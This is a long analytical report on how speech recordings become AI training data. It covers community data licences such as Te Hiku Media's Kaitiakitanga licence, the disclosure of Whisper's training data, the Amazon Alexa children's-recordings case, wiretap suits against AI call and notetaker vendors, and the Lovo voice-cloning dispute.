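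Restrictive licences mainly constrain people who choose to obey them. A large company trains its models in private, so a community may never learn that its recordings were included. A local start-up or a university is easier to spot and less able to pay. Unless enforcement improves, a licence meant to restrain large technology companies could mostly inconvenience the small developers the community wanted to help. Mozilla's account requirement causes a milder inconvenience, since researchers can no longer simply load the current corpus from Hugging Face.

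A community that changes its mind about CC0 can release new recordings under stricter terms, but it can't revoke the licence on those it has already released. A few hundred more hours under a different licence would make little difference in English, but in a language with almost no other recorded speech, the first hundred hours may be most of what a developer needs. The choice of licence therefore matters most at the start, before the community has had much chance to see what companies do with its data.

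## Whisper and Te Hiku Media: undisclosed sources and a Māori data licence

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and explained how it had cleaned the data, but did not name the websites the recordings came from. Some of the audio was labelled as te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, objected. It shares its own collection of Māori speech only with people whose purposes it approves. Common Voice's volunteers gave up that kind of control when they released their recordings under CC0.

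### What OpenAI disclosed

For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected audio that already had a transcript online. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts. Another 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English text so the model could learn to translate. An appendix gives the hours for each language. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) reproduces some of these figures, from 23,446 hours for Mandarin to 688 for Hebrew.

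The OpenAI researchers described their filters in some detail. Many transcripts on the internet come from other speech recognisers, so they removed those that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. They also dropped recordings whose spoken language did not match the transcript, except those with English transcripts, which they used as translation data. After removing near-duplicate transcripts and training a first model, they measured its error rate on each data source. They then inspected the sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates, and removed the poor ones.

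That last step suggests that OpenAI had a list of its sources, or at least of the larger ones. It could have listed each website with the hours taken from it, as it did for languages. Radford and colleagues do not explain why they left this out, and they do not describe any check on whether the speakers or website owners had given permission.

Many of the transcripts used to train Whisper named the speaker, so early versions tended to output guesses at speakers' names. OpenAI stopped this by briefly training the models on transcripts without names. In their acknowledgements, Radford and colleagues thank the "millions of people" who helped to create the training data, most of whom probably don't know they were thanked.

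The results also show why recordings of small languages are valuable to a developer. Across languages, Whisper's word error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training data, which means roughly that

word error rate ∝ (hours of training data)^(−1/4)

By this rule, adding 100 hours would cut errors by about 16% for a language that already has 100 hours, but by about 0.1% for Mandarin. Most languages in the dataset had less than 1,000 hours.

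### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI said less about later models. It trained an improved version, large-v2, on the same data for longer. For large-v3, released in November 2023, it gave only two totals on the model page, 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. When it launched GPT-4o Transcribe in March 2025, it mentioned specialised audio datasets but gave no number of hours.

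Google was more open in 2023 about the general source of the training data for its Universal Speech Model. It trained the model on 12 million hours of speech in more than 300 languages, taken largely from YouTube, which it owns, but did not list the videos. Its later technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists audio and video among the types of training data but does not give the number of hours.

Anyone can download MiniCPM-o 4.5, but its developer says little about the training data, describing it as "millions of hours" from "diverse sources". Listing sources is feasible even at Whisper's scale. *MOSEL* (2024) brings together 950,000 hours of speech in the 24 official languages of the European Union from openly licensed datasets, for developers who want to train fully open models. The collection is much less useful for small languages, because it has only 17 hours of transcribed Irish and some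 of its transcripts come from Whisper, which gets about three-quarters of the words wrong in Maltese.

In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had also used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and had trained its language model GPT-4 on the transcripts. According to the newspaper, some OpenAI employees had discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that it curated a unique dataset for each model. Google told the newspaper that it trained its own models on some YouTube content, as its agreements with creators allowed.

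Even if a speaker's voice is not in a speech corpus, a language model could still learn from their words. For example, it could be trained on a transcript of a personal story they told in a video, without processing the audio.

### The 1,381 hours of Māori

Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. The appendix to OpenAI's Whisper paper lists these hours under translation, so they consist of audio that software classified as Māori, paired with English text.

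Some of that audio may not be Māori. Radford and colleagues found that most of the 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data was English speech that the software had misidentified as Welsh. They do not report checking the Māori data in the same way. *Beyond WER* (2025), a study of how Whisper treats different languages, warns that such errors could also affect conclusions about other languages. However, large-v2 scored 10.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of translation from Māori into English, compared with 1.4 for Yoruba. It probably could not have done that without some genuine Māori speech in its training data.

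OpenAI has not said which websites supplied Whisper's training audio, who was speaking or what the speakers had agreed to. The published figures also don't show whether any of Te Hiku's broadcasts were included.

Members of Te Hiku's team criticised this in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called it ground-breaking for a single model to transcribe many languages, but asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and "who gave them access to it" (quoted in Willison, 2023). They also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build something from the data and release it as open source. That right matters because OpenAI's licence for Whisper lets anyone build products with it. If OpenAI had no right to use a recording, making the model free does not solve the problem.

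Whisper has so far been of limited benefit for Māori, though a defender could argue that a free tool helps a language with few speakers. In OpenAI's own tests, large-v2 had a word error rate of 38.5% on Māori, compared with 5.6% on Russian. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on interviews that mixed English with Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. The best version, large-v3, was good enough for a first draft of the English passages, but people still had to correct the passages in the other languages.

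### How Te Hiku built its collection

Te Hiku began as a radio station in December 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. It recorded interviews with elders who were native speakers, and it taped, and later filmed, important community events. In 2013 it met with elders and other native speakers, who confirmed its purpose of passing on the Māori spoken in the far north and approved a move into digital media. The station describes this history in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), whose title means "living language transmitted intergenerationally".

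It then digitised thousands of hours of recordings and put material online in 2014, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. Te Hiku chose not to rely on the big video platforms, whose terms require users to sign over some rights. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku's own platform holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century. About 20 Māori radio stations also use the platform.

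Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku set out to build a speech recogniser, with funding from a government programme in 2018. It needed recordings with accurate transcripts and asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud in an app. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had made 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours, in ten days. These people knew they were helping to teach computers their language. Most speakers in the older archive could not have known that when they spoke on the radio, and many have since died.

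For the archive, Te Hiku therefore relies partly on its standing with the speakers' families and tribes. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how language specialists transcribe and review each recording before anyone can train a model on it. They can remove offensive material and withhold knowledge that only certain people should have. This process is much closer to the speakers than anything in Whisper's pipeline, but it relies on the community's judgement rather than each speaker's own consent.

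The specialists can also stop Te Hiku from releasing a model. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier models spelled such words correctly. A new model had a lower overall error rate but sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense, for *whakamua* ("forward"). The team held it back because it worked poorly for the people it was meant for. They suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the problem, and fixed it with about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages.

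Over several versions of its model, Te Hiku increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, not all of it Māori, and reduced the word error rate from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku chose the test sentences itself, so the result isn't directly comparable with Whisper's 38.5%. The design of the model also changed, so the improvement didn't come from better data alone.

Te Hiku says it will not release its Māori data openly, and it has turned down outside companies. When it publicly described an approach by Lionbridge, an American translation company, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru gave a mixed response. He argues that Māori have themselves commercialised the language, for instance by charging for an online dictionary, and that people object only when someone threatens a Māori-owned business. Te Hiku speaks for five tribes, but it does not automatically speak for every Māori person whose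 voice is in the archive.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku's position is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their languages and their knowledge. The station links this principle to the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control traditional knowledge and oral traditions. Its licence sets rules based on this principle and has several versions, because a recording, a transcription service and a pronunciation app need different terms.

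*Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship. Te Hiku promises to look after the recordings people have entrusted to it, and the tools made from them, according to Māori customs and with respect for the people the recordings came from. It does not claim to own the recordings. The first clause of its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers an online service for processing Māori speech, keeps guardianship of the service with Te Hiku, so users get access without acquiring the technology. In court, Te Hiku would probably still have to rely on more familiar grounds such as copyright or contract.

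People may use the service if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku considers requests for data in the same way. It can therefore approve a school and refuse an advertising company, but an applicant can't tell from the text alone how it will decide.

The service's licence bans using it for surveillance, for tracking or to build collections of Māori language data, according to Kukutai (2024). If the licence allowed such collections, another company could use Te Hiku's transcripts to train a competing model without receiving the archive. OpenAI similarly trained Whisper large-v3 mostly on transcripts from an earlier model. The terms for the station's transcription website include a similar ban.

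**Users' own recordings.** Organisations that send recordings to the service remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku Media may use them to improve the service. People who use the pronunciation app give up more control, because its terms make Te Hiku Media the guardian of what they say into the app and allow it to train its models on those recordings.

Any benefit from the data should go back to its source and support Te Hiku's work on the language. The station does not specify a fixed fee or percentage.

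Te Hiku calls the licence a "living license" and expects to revise it. Being able to revise the terms is useful when technology changes quickly, since the people who wrote the terms for old audiobooks and telephone calls did not anticipate voice cloning. It also makes the licence riskier for a developer, who may spend years on a product without knowing what the terms will be.

A New Zealand government innovation lab also made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, staff put the conditions inside each image, report or video so that they stay with it. Whisper's 30-second segments would be harder to label this way, but a dataset maker could at least repeat the terms in every clip's metadata. Separately, a media release from RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, about archive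 recordings in a project involving Te Hiku rules out any reuse beyond what the parties have agreed.

### Two African licences

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, and the Esethu licence are also meant to return some value to the people who supply the data. Both were written out of the concern, already raised about CC0, that giving everyone the same permission favours those with the most money and computing power. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, makes this argument about African datasets in general.

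NOODL resembles a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and makes people share adaptations on the same terms, but it adds a duty for users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income. Before using a dataset, they must provide a benefit that its provider has specified, which could be money, computing time, training or a role in developing the technology. In *NOODL*, Tarkowski (2026) describes the licence's first use, for a speech corpus in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who had helped to create the corpus chose the licence in workshops. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's analysis and also supported the licence's development.

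Lelapa AI, a South African company, developed the Esethu licence with several partners. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried it on ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight paid speakers. Anyone may use the recordings for non-commercial research. Companies must ask for a commercial licence, but African companies pay no fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The partners must spend all commercial proceeds on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if they agree, another African language.

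The table shows what four users would have to do under each licence.

| User | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher in London | Ask Te Hiku | Provide the specified benefit | Use it freely for non-commercial research |
| Kenyan company in Nairobi | Ask Te Hiku | Use it freely | Ask, but pay no fee |
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Ask Te Hiku | Use it freely | Ask and pay |
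| American company in San Francisco | Ask Te Hiku | Provide the specified benefit | Ask and pay |
| Who has to enforce the terms | Te Hiku | The dataset's provider | The partners behind the dataset |

NOODL produces some odd results. It requires something in return from a student in London but not from a large technology company in Shanghai, because the World Bank did not class China as high-income when Tarkowski wrote. An American company might also be able to avoid the requirement by using the data through an office in Nairobi, since the rule depends on where the user is. Esethu's test of registration, headquarters and shareholding deals with both problems, but it also charges companies in poor countries outside Africa.

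### Enforcement and revenue

All three licences depend on someone asking for the data. OpenAI assembled Whisper's training set without asking speakers or communities, and a better-written licence would not have changed that. Like Mozilla's ban on re-hosting, Te Hiku's terms don't bind a developer that never accepted them. Te Hiku might have a copyright claim over a copied broadcast, but it would first have to discover the copying. Statistical tests can sometimes suggest that a model has trained on a recording, and some laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

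Controlling the files protects data more effectively than the wording of a licence. Te Hiku keeps its archive on its own servers, so a company can't simply buy a copy or download a packaged corpus. But Te Hiku also broadcasts publicly, and its livestreams and social media clips are easy to record. The archive is meant to pass on a language, and Te Hiku acknowledges that locking Indigenous knowledge away can also keep it from the community's own people.

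The African licences have had little demonstrated effect so far. Tarkowski described NOODL in April 2026 as one licence applied to one dataset, and asked what a community could do if a company broke the terms. Monitoring use and agreeing on benefits take continuing work, which small dataset makers may not have the resources for. He reported no case of enforcement and no benefit received.

For Esethu, Rajab and colleagues give a projection instead of actual revenue. They suggest that licence fees could help the isiXhosa corpus grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. This looks far too optimistic. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, that adds up to

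3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, it would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The projection must depend on much cheaper recording or on other income that the stated figures leave out.

Te Hiku has had more success, but largely with public money. In 2019 the government agreed to fund Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, for seven years from 2020. The licence has helped Te Hiku keep control of what it built with that money. There is less evidence that the licence earns enough to replace the grant.

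### The effect on research

Researchers who support open data worry that community licences will slow work on the languages that need it most. One problem is that licences can conflict. Van Gassen (2026) points out in *Open but Incompatible*, a study of African language datasets, that even two standard Creative Commons licences can be incompatible. If one licence requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms and another bans commercial use, nobody can combine the material they cover and publish it as a single dataset. Custom licences make combining data harder still. A developer with ten hours of isiXhosa under Esethu and a few more under NOODL may be unable to publish them together, although combining small collections is often the only way to get enough speech.

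Delay is another problem. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media warned in 2023 that its small team could not respond to every request and would put Indigenous communities first. That priority is sensible for Te Hiku, but a doctoral student elsewhere might never get an answer. Te Hiku itself has benefited from openness, since it built its first speech recogniser with Mozilla's open-source software. It could fairly reply that software, unlike speech data, does not contain recordings of people's families.

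The objection also overlooks that, without a restrictive licence, communities would sometimes publish nothing. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, with English translations. Its makers did not release them because they had no African licence that would benefit the contributors. In such cases, a restrictive licence makes more data available, even if it is less convenient than CC0.

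The case for Te Hiku's caution seems strongest for the archive of elders' recordings, because the speakers cannot be asked again and may have shared knowledge that was never meant for everyone. It is weaker for phrases that volunteers read aloud in an app, if the volunteers would be happy to share them more widely. Some research also doesn't require Te Hiku to hand over audio. To measure progress in Māori speech recognition, for example, an outside developer could send Te Hiku a model to test on its collection and receive only the error rates.

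## Voice assistants and recorded calls: speech collected from users

A voice assistant has to process people's speech to answer them, so the company that runs it can gather training data without setting out to build a corpus. Businesses that use AI to answer telephone calls or take notes in meetings gather speech similarly. Usually one person accepts the terms, but the microphone also picks up family members, callers or colleagues who haven't. Unlike Te Hiku Media, which can turn down a request for its archive, these speakers often don't know that there is anything to refuse.

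### How a request becomes training data

Amazon's Echo speakers, which run the Alexa assistant, listen for a sound pattern that matches their wake word, usually "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device doesn't store or upload audio until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. Once activated, it lights up and streams the request to Amazon's servers, along with a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word.

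Amazon's servers transcribe a user's spoken request to Alexa, and the transcript is used to determine the response. Amazon keeps the recording and the transcript until the user deletes them, unless the user has chosen automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months.

Amazon picks what it calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions for people to review. Alexa has so much traffic that even this sample takes a lot of work. In 2019, Bloomberg found that thousands of employees and contractors around the world were listening to Echo clips (Engadget, 2019). Amazon didn't deny this but said it labelled only a small portion of recordings.

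A reviewer might find that a customer asked for the weather in Austin but Alexa transcribed the city as "Boston". A speech recognition model can then learn from the audio paired with the corrected transcript. Amazon argues that it needs real requests because customers have different accents and use Alexa in noisy rooms. It may also use the interactions to improve other products, such as its shopping search.

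Amazon knows which account each recording came from, so one customer's speech should be far easier to find and delete than one speaker's in Emilia, which has only anonymous speaker codes.

### The 2023 case over children's recordings

In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for failing to delete users' voice recordings properly. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA's rules require a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, to delete the data if the parent asks, and to keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

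More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their name, birth date and gender, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default, even if a child had stopped using Alexa years before. It said it kept them to answer the child, let parents review old recordings, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. It also said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

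The government also alleged that until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other databases and continued using it to improve its products. The text disappeared from the user's screen along with the "play" button, so the transcript seemed to have been deleted too. Amazon had argued in a 2019 letter that customers wouldn't want deleting a recording to cancel an alarm they had asked for. That is a good reason to keep the alarm, but it doesn't justify keeping a transcript of what a child said.

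The government also alleged that for about a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings, and that roughly half of them had no business need for it.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and in July 2023 a federal court approved the terms. The $25 million penalty was equal to about 25 minutes of Amazon's revenue at the time, or about $31 for each child's profile. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) also requires Amazon to:

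- find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it;
- delete recordings and full transcripts when a user asks, and all of a child's personal information when a parent asks;
- stop using deleted data to create or improve any model or other "data product";
- explain why it keeps voice data and how to delete it, and not mislead users about either.

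### What the order allows Amazon to keep

The order does not limit Amazon's use of models it built before it processed a deletion request. If a parent asks Amazon on 1 June to delete a child's recordings, Amazon can't use them for a model it trains in July, but it can keep using a model it trained on them in May. Amazon now tells customers this on its privacy page.

The FTC has sometimes demanded more, as in 2022, when it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms it had developed with data from children who used its weight-loss app. A similar order against Amazon would have been much more disruptive, because Alexa's models also learned from millions of adults. This gives large companies an odd advantage, because regulators are less likely to order a model destroyed if its training data mixed children's speech with enough other data.

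The order also leaves a gap for recordings that Amazon has separated from an account. It does not count an adult's recording as "voice information" if nobody could reasonably link it to other personal details, and Amazon warns that deletion requests may not cover these copies. An adult's voice might still be recognisable from a voiceprint. The gap probably does not extend to children, because the order treats any audio file containing a child's voice as personal information.

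The order also sets up a 20-year privacy programme, with yearly reviews of which employees need access to data. The programme covers only location data from the Alexa app, which Amazon had also failed to delete, not voice recordings.

### The end of local processing

Until 2025, some Echo customers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that processed their speech on the device, so they didn't have to rely on Amazon to delete their audio. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices*. The company was adding generative AI features to Alexa that run on its servers.

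Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used the opt-out setting, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. This is weak evidence that customers didn't care, because most of them could not have chosen the setting. It worked on only three devices, in the United States and in English.

Amazon moved the affected customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings". Their audio, which used to stay at home, now goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request, though customers have to trust the company to do so. Amazon keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last interaction in that conversation and may use it to improve its services. Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, stops working.

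### Recordings nobody meant to make

Sometimes an Echo mistakes another sound for its wake word and records a private conversation. An internal Amazon document put the rate of these "false wakes" at about one in a million decisions. A device makes about 2.4 million such decisions a month, so it makes two or three accidental recordings in that time. About 1% of all Alexa recordings are accidental.

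These figures come from a long-running lawsuit, *Garner v. Amazon*. In March 2026 the judge dismissed its consumer protection claim in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amazon had told customers that false wakes happen. The judge was willing to assume that some of Amazon's older statements about keeping and deleting recordings were misleading, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read those statements. Few people read privacy policies, so this reasoning makes it hard for ordinary customers to sue over a misleading one.

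People who lived with an Echo but had never registered one did better. Amazon wrote its terms to bind everyone who uses Alexa under the account, but the judge held that using a device doesn't mean accepting the contract of whoever bought it. Three such people, from Washington, Florida and Maryland, can pursue their wiretap claims individually but not on behalf of a class. A fourth lost because he had bought the Echo with his wife and authorised her to set it up for both of them.

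The judge also distinguished commands from conversations. The Washington plaintiff consented to recording when she spoke to Alexa, because it can't work otherwise, but that consent didn't cover her conversations with her husband in the same room. Her claim covers only the period before she sued in 2021. After that, she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device, which the judge treated as consent. A resident who objects but can't persuade the rest of the household to unplug the speaker may therefore lose the right to complain.

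Amazon is liable under federal law only if it intercepted these conversations intentionally, which is a question for trial. In May 2026 Amazon was opposing an attempt to revive the class consumer claim, according to Law360's case page, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over its assistant, Siri, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle a similar one (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Google's users alleged that its assistant recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google", partly to improve its speech recognition, and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors and used private conversations to target adverts. Google denies wrongdoing.

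A judge approved Google's $68 million settlement over Assistant privacy on 13 October 2026. In *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, Rijo (2026) calculates that people who bought a device will get about $18 to $56 each, and people recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. Lawyers will get $22.7 million plus costs. People recorded by mistake will get less because their legal case was weaker. In 2022 the judge let buyers sue as a class, but not users who were recorded accidentally or whose recordings went to human reviewers.

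Users continue to file similar claims. In October 2026 a user sued Meta, alleging that its smart glasses had recorded him without the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). Amazon also faces an Illinois case over Alexa voiceprints on behalf of 1.2 million users (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, 2025).

### Who handles a recorded call

An Alexa recording goes to the company that made the device. A call to a business, such as a restaurant that uses an AI agent to answer its telephone, can pass through several companies, and the caller may know of only one.

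| Party | Part in the call | What it has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Places an order and gives a name and card number | Perhaps nothing beyond staying on the line after a notice |
| Restaurant | Chooses the software and any notice | The vendor's contract |
| Software vendor | Answers, transcribes and may store the call | Its contracts with the restaurant and its own suppliers |
| Model developer | May supply the model that processes the audio or text | Its contract with the vendor |

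The vendor and the model developer may be the same company. If they are separate, the restaurant may never have seen the contract between them, and the caller has seen neither that contract nor the restaurant's contract with the vendor. Online meetings are similar, since one participant chooses a notetaker that transcribes everyone.

### Is the vendor a tool or a third party?

US federal law generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant consents. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, which dates from 1967, is stricter, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation without proving a financial loss. Three of its sections matter most here:

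- **Section 631** prohibits intercepting a communication in transit without authorisation.
- **Section 632** prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication unless everyone in it consents.
- **Section 632.7** requires everyone's consent to record certain calls on mobile and cordless phones.

Under section 631, a participant cannot unlawfully intercept their own conversation, so the claim depends on whether the vendor was a third party listening to the call or merely the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder. If it was a tool, only the caller and the restaurant took part, and the claim fails.

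Federal judges in California have disagreed about when a vendor that records a company's customers counts as an extension of that company. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated a vendor that recorded visits to a customer's website as an extension of that customer because the vendor had not used the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, regardless of whether it did. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a third judge applied this capability test to Google's call-centre software and let the claim continue, although Google's terms required a customer's permission before Google could train on that customer's data.

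The capability test suits AI because a caller cannot find out what a vendor did with a recording on its own servers. But the test can also apply to vendors that have done nothing wrong, since almost any company that stores audio could train on it. A sensible middle position would be to treat the vendor as a tool if its contract bars it from using recordings for its own purposes, even with a customer's consent.

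Section 632 applies to participants as well as outsiders, so the tool argument helps a defendant less, but plaintiffs must show that the call was confidential. A caller who has heard that the call "will be recorded" can't easily claim that she expected otherwise. She can still argue that she agreed to a recording by the restaurant and not to training by an AI company.

### The 2026 lawsuits

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a case brought by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She alleges that the agent transcribed the call and collected her name and card details, and that SoundHound kept the information to improve its models. To argue that SoundHound is a third party, she quotes its privacy policy, in which the company acknowledges using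 conversations to improve its services. Vendors that are open about training therefore give plaintiffs evidence that vaguer competitors do not. This gives vendors a bad incentive to be vague, which a rule requiring all of them to disclose training would reduce.

*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a meeting assistant that takes audio directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no bot appears in the list of participants. The plaintiff alleges that Granola advertises this as a benefit. Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the user's video, but only if the user turns these features on. Granola also allegedly trains on anonymised meeting data on some plans unless the customer opts out, which other participants can't do without an account.

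The Granola plaintiff also sues under federal law, where the user's consent would normally be enough. That consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception was to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the plaintiff argues that Granola's breaches of California law qualify. If the argument succeeds, breaking California's stricter rule would in effect also break federal law.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Status in autumn 2026 |
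|---|---|---|
| SoundHound | Kept and used a restaurant call to improve its models | Complaint in California state court; no ruling reported |
| Granola | Recorded meetings without other participants' knowledge | Complaint in federal court; no ruling reported |
| Google | Turned on Gemini by default in email, chat and video calls | Dismissed in July; plaintiffs have amended their complaint |
| Zoom | Collected voiceprints through its AI Companion | New complaint under Illinois biometric law |

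The Google case, *Thele v. Google*, is the only one of the four with a reported ruling. The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini, Google's AI model, had accessed, or explained how this had harmed them. They also couldn't seek an order to stop the practice, because they could turn the features off themselves. The judge gave them permission to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The ruling doesn't establish that Google's conduct was lawful. Users in such cases may need internal records to prove what a company accessed, but they usually can't demand those records until their case survives dismissal.

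Richards (2026) explains in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* that the claim against Zoom concerns voiceprints, not wiretapping. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes another suit, which alleges that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations.

Some companies are acting before the courts do. By June 2026, corporate lawyers had begun removing AI notetakers before meetings started, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

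### Controls and the failures they prevent

| Control | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for training | The company trains on speech before the user has made a choice | The user chooses for everyone else in the recording |
| Opt-out from training | The company keeps training after a user objects | Most users never find the setting |
| Notice to all participants | People speak without knowing about the recording | The notice omits the vendor or the training |
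| Retention limit | Old recordings pile up and staff find new uses for them | Trained models and separate transcripts remain |
| Contract clause against vendor training | The vendor turns a customer's calls into its own training data | Callers can't check whether the vendor complies |

Opting in gives the clearest evidence of consent, but it doesn't cover everything a microphone picks up. Some of the Google users who were recorded by accident had opted in to having their audio saved, but they presumably expected Google to save their requests, not their private conversations.

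Users have to do the work of opting out. In 2019, Alexa customers had to go through several menus to find the settings for opting out of training (Fortune, 2019). A guest in the house or a caller to a restaurant has no account in which to change such settings.

Notice is the only control in the table that reaches those people directly. Callers learn very little from "This call will be recorded." A fuller notice could read: "An AI system from another company is answering this call. It will keep a recording and may use it to train its software. To speak to a member of staff without it, press 1." The last sentence matters because a caller with no other way to reach the business has little choice. In a meeting, the software could post the notice automatically instead of leaving it to the user.

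Retention limits are useful even when nobody objects, since a company can't lose, misuse or retrain on a recording it no longer has. They need to cover every copy. After the Alexa case, the FTC advised businesses to also delete files in back-ups and separate databases.

A contract clause is probably the most effective control for business calls, because a business such as a restaurant can negotiate with the vendor and the caller can't. To protect callers, the clause should bar training on audio, transcripts and anonymised copies, and bind the vendor's own suppliers. It should also have no exception for training with the business's permission, since the business would then be giving permission to use the caller's voice.

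## Lovo and Neon: recordings bought from speakers

The speakers recorded for Lovo and Neon made an agreement with the buyer and were offered money, unlike callers to a restaurant, who make no agreement with the company that trains on their calls. Lovo is a California company that sold synthetic voices for adverts and videos. Two voice actors had sold it recordings for a limited purpose, and in 2024 they sued, saying Lovo broke that agreement by cloning their voices. In September 2025, the app Neon began paying people by the minute for recordings of their phone calls. Its users accepted an agreement so broad that Neon would find it hard to break.

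### Two jobs on Fiverr

Lovo found both actors on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" asked Linnea Sage to read some scripts. When she asked what they were for, the user replied that they were test scripts for radio adverts, that nobody outside the company would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid her $400.

In May 2020 another anonymous user approached Paul Lehrman, who asked more questions. The user told him the recordings were for internal, academic research, promised the company would use the scripts for nothing else, and confirmed that it would not rearrange his words. Lovo paid him $1,200 for the recordings.

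In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast partly narrated by a voice they thought identical to Lehrman's. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and a copy of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It said its use was "fully permissioned", sales were negligible and it had removed the voices anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available.

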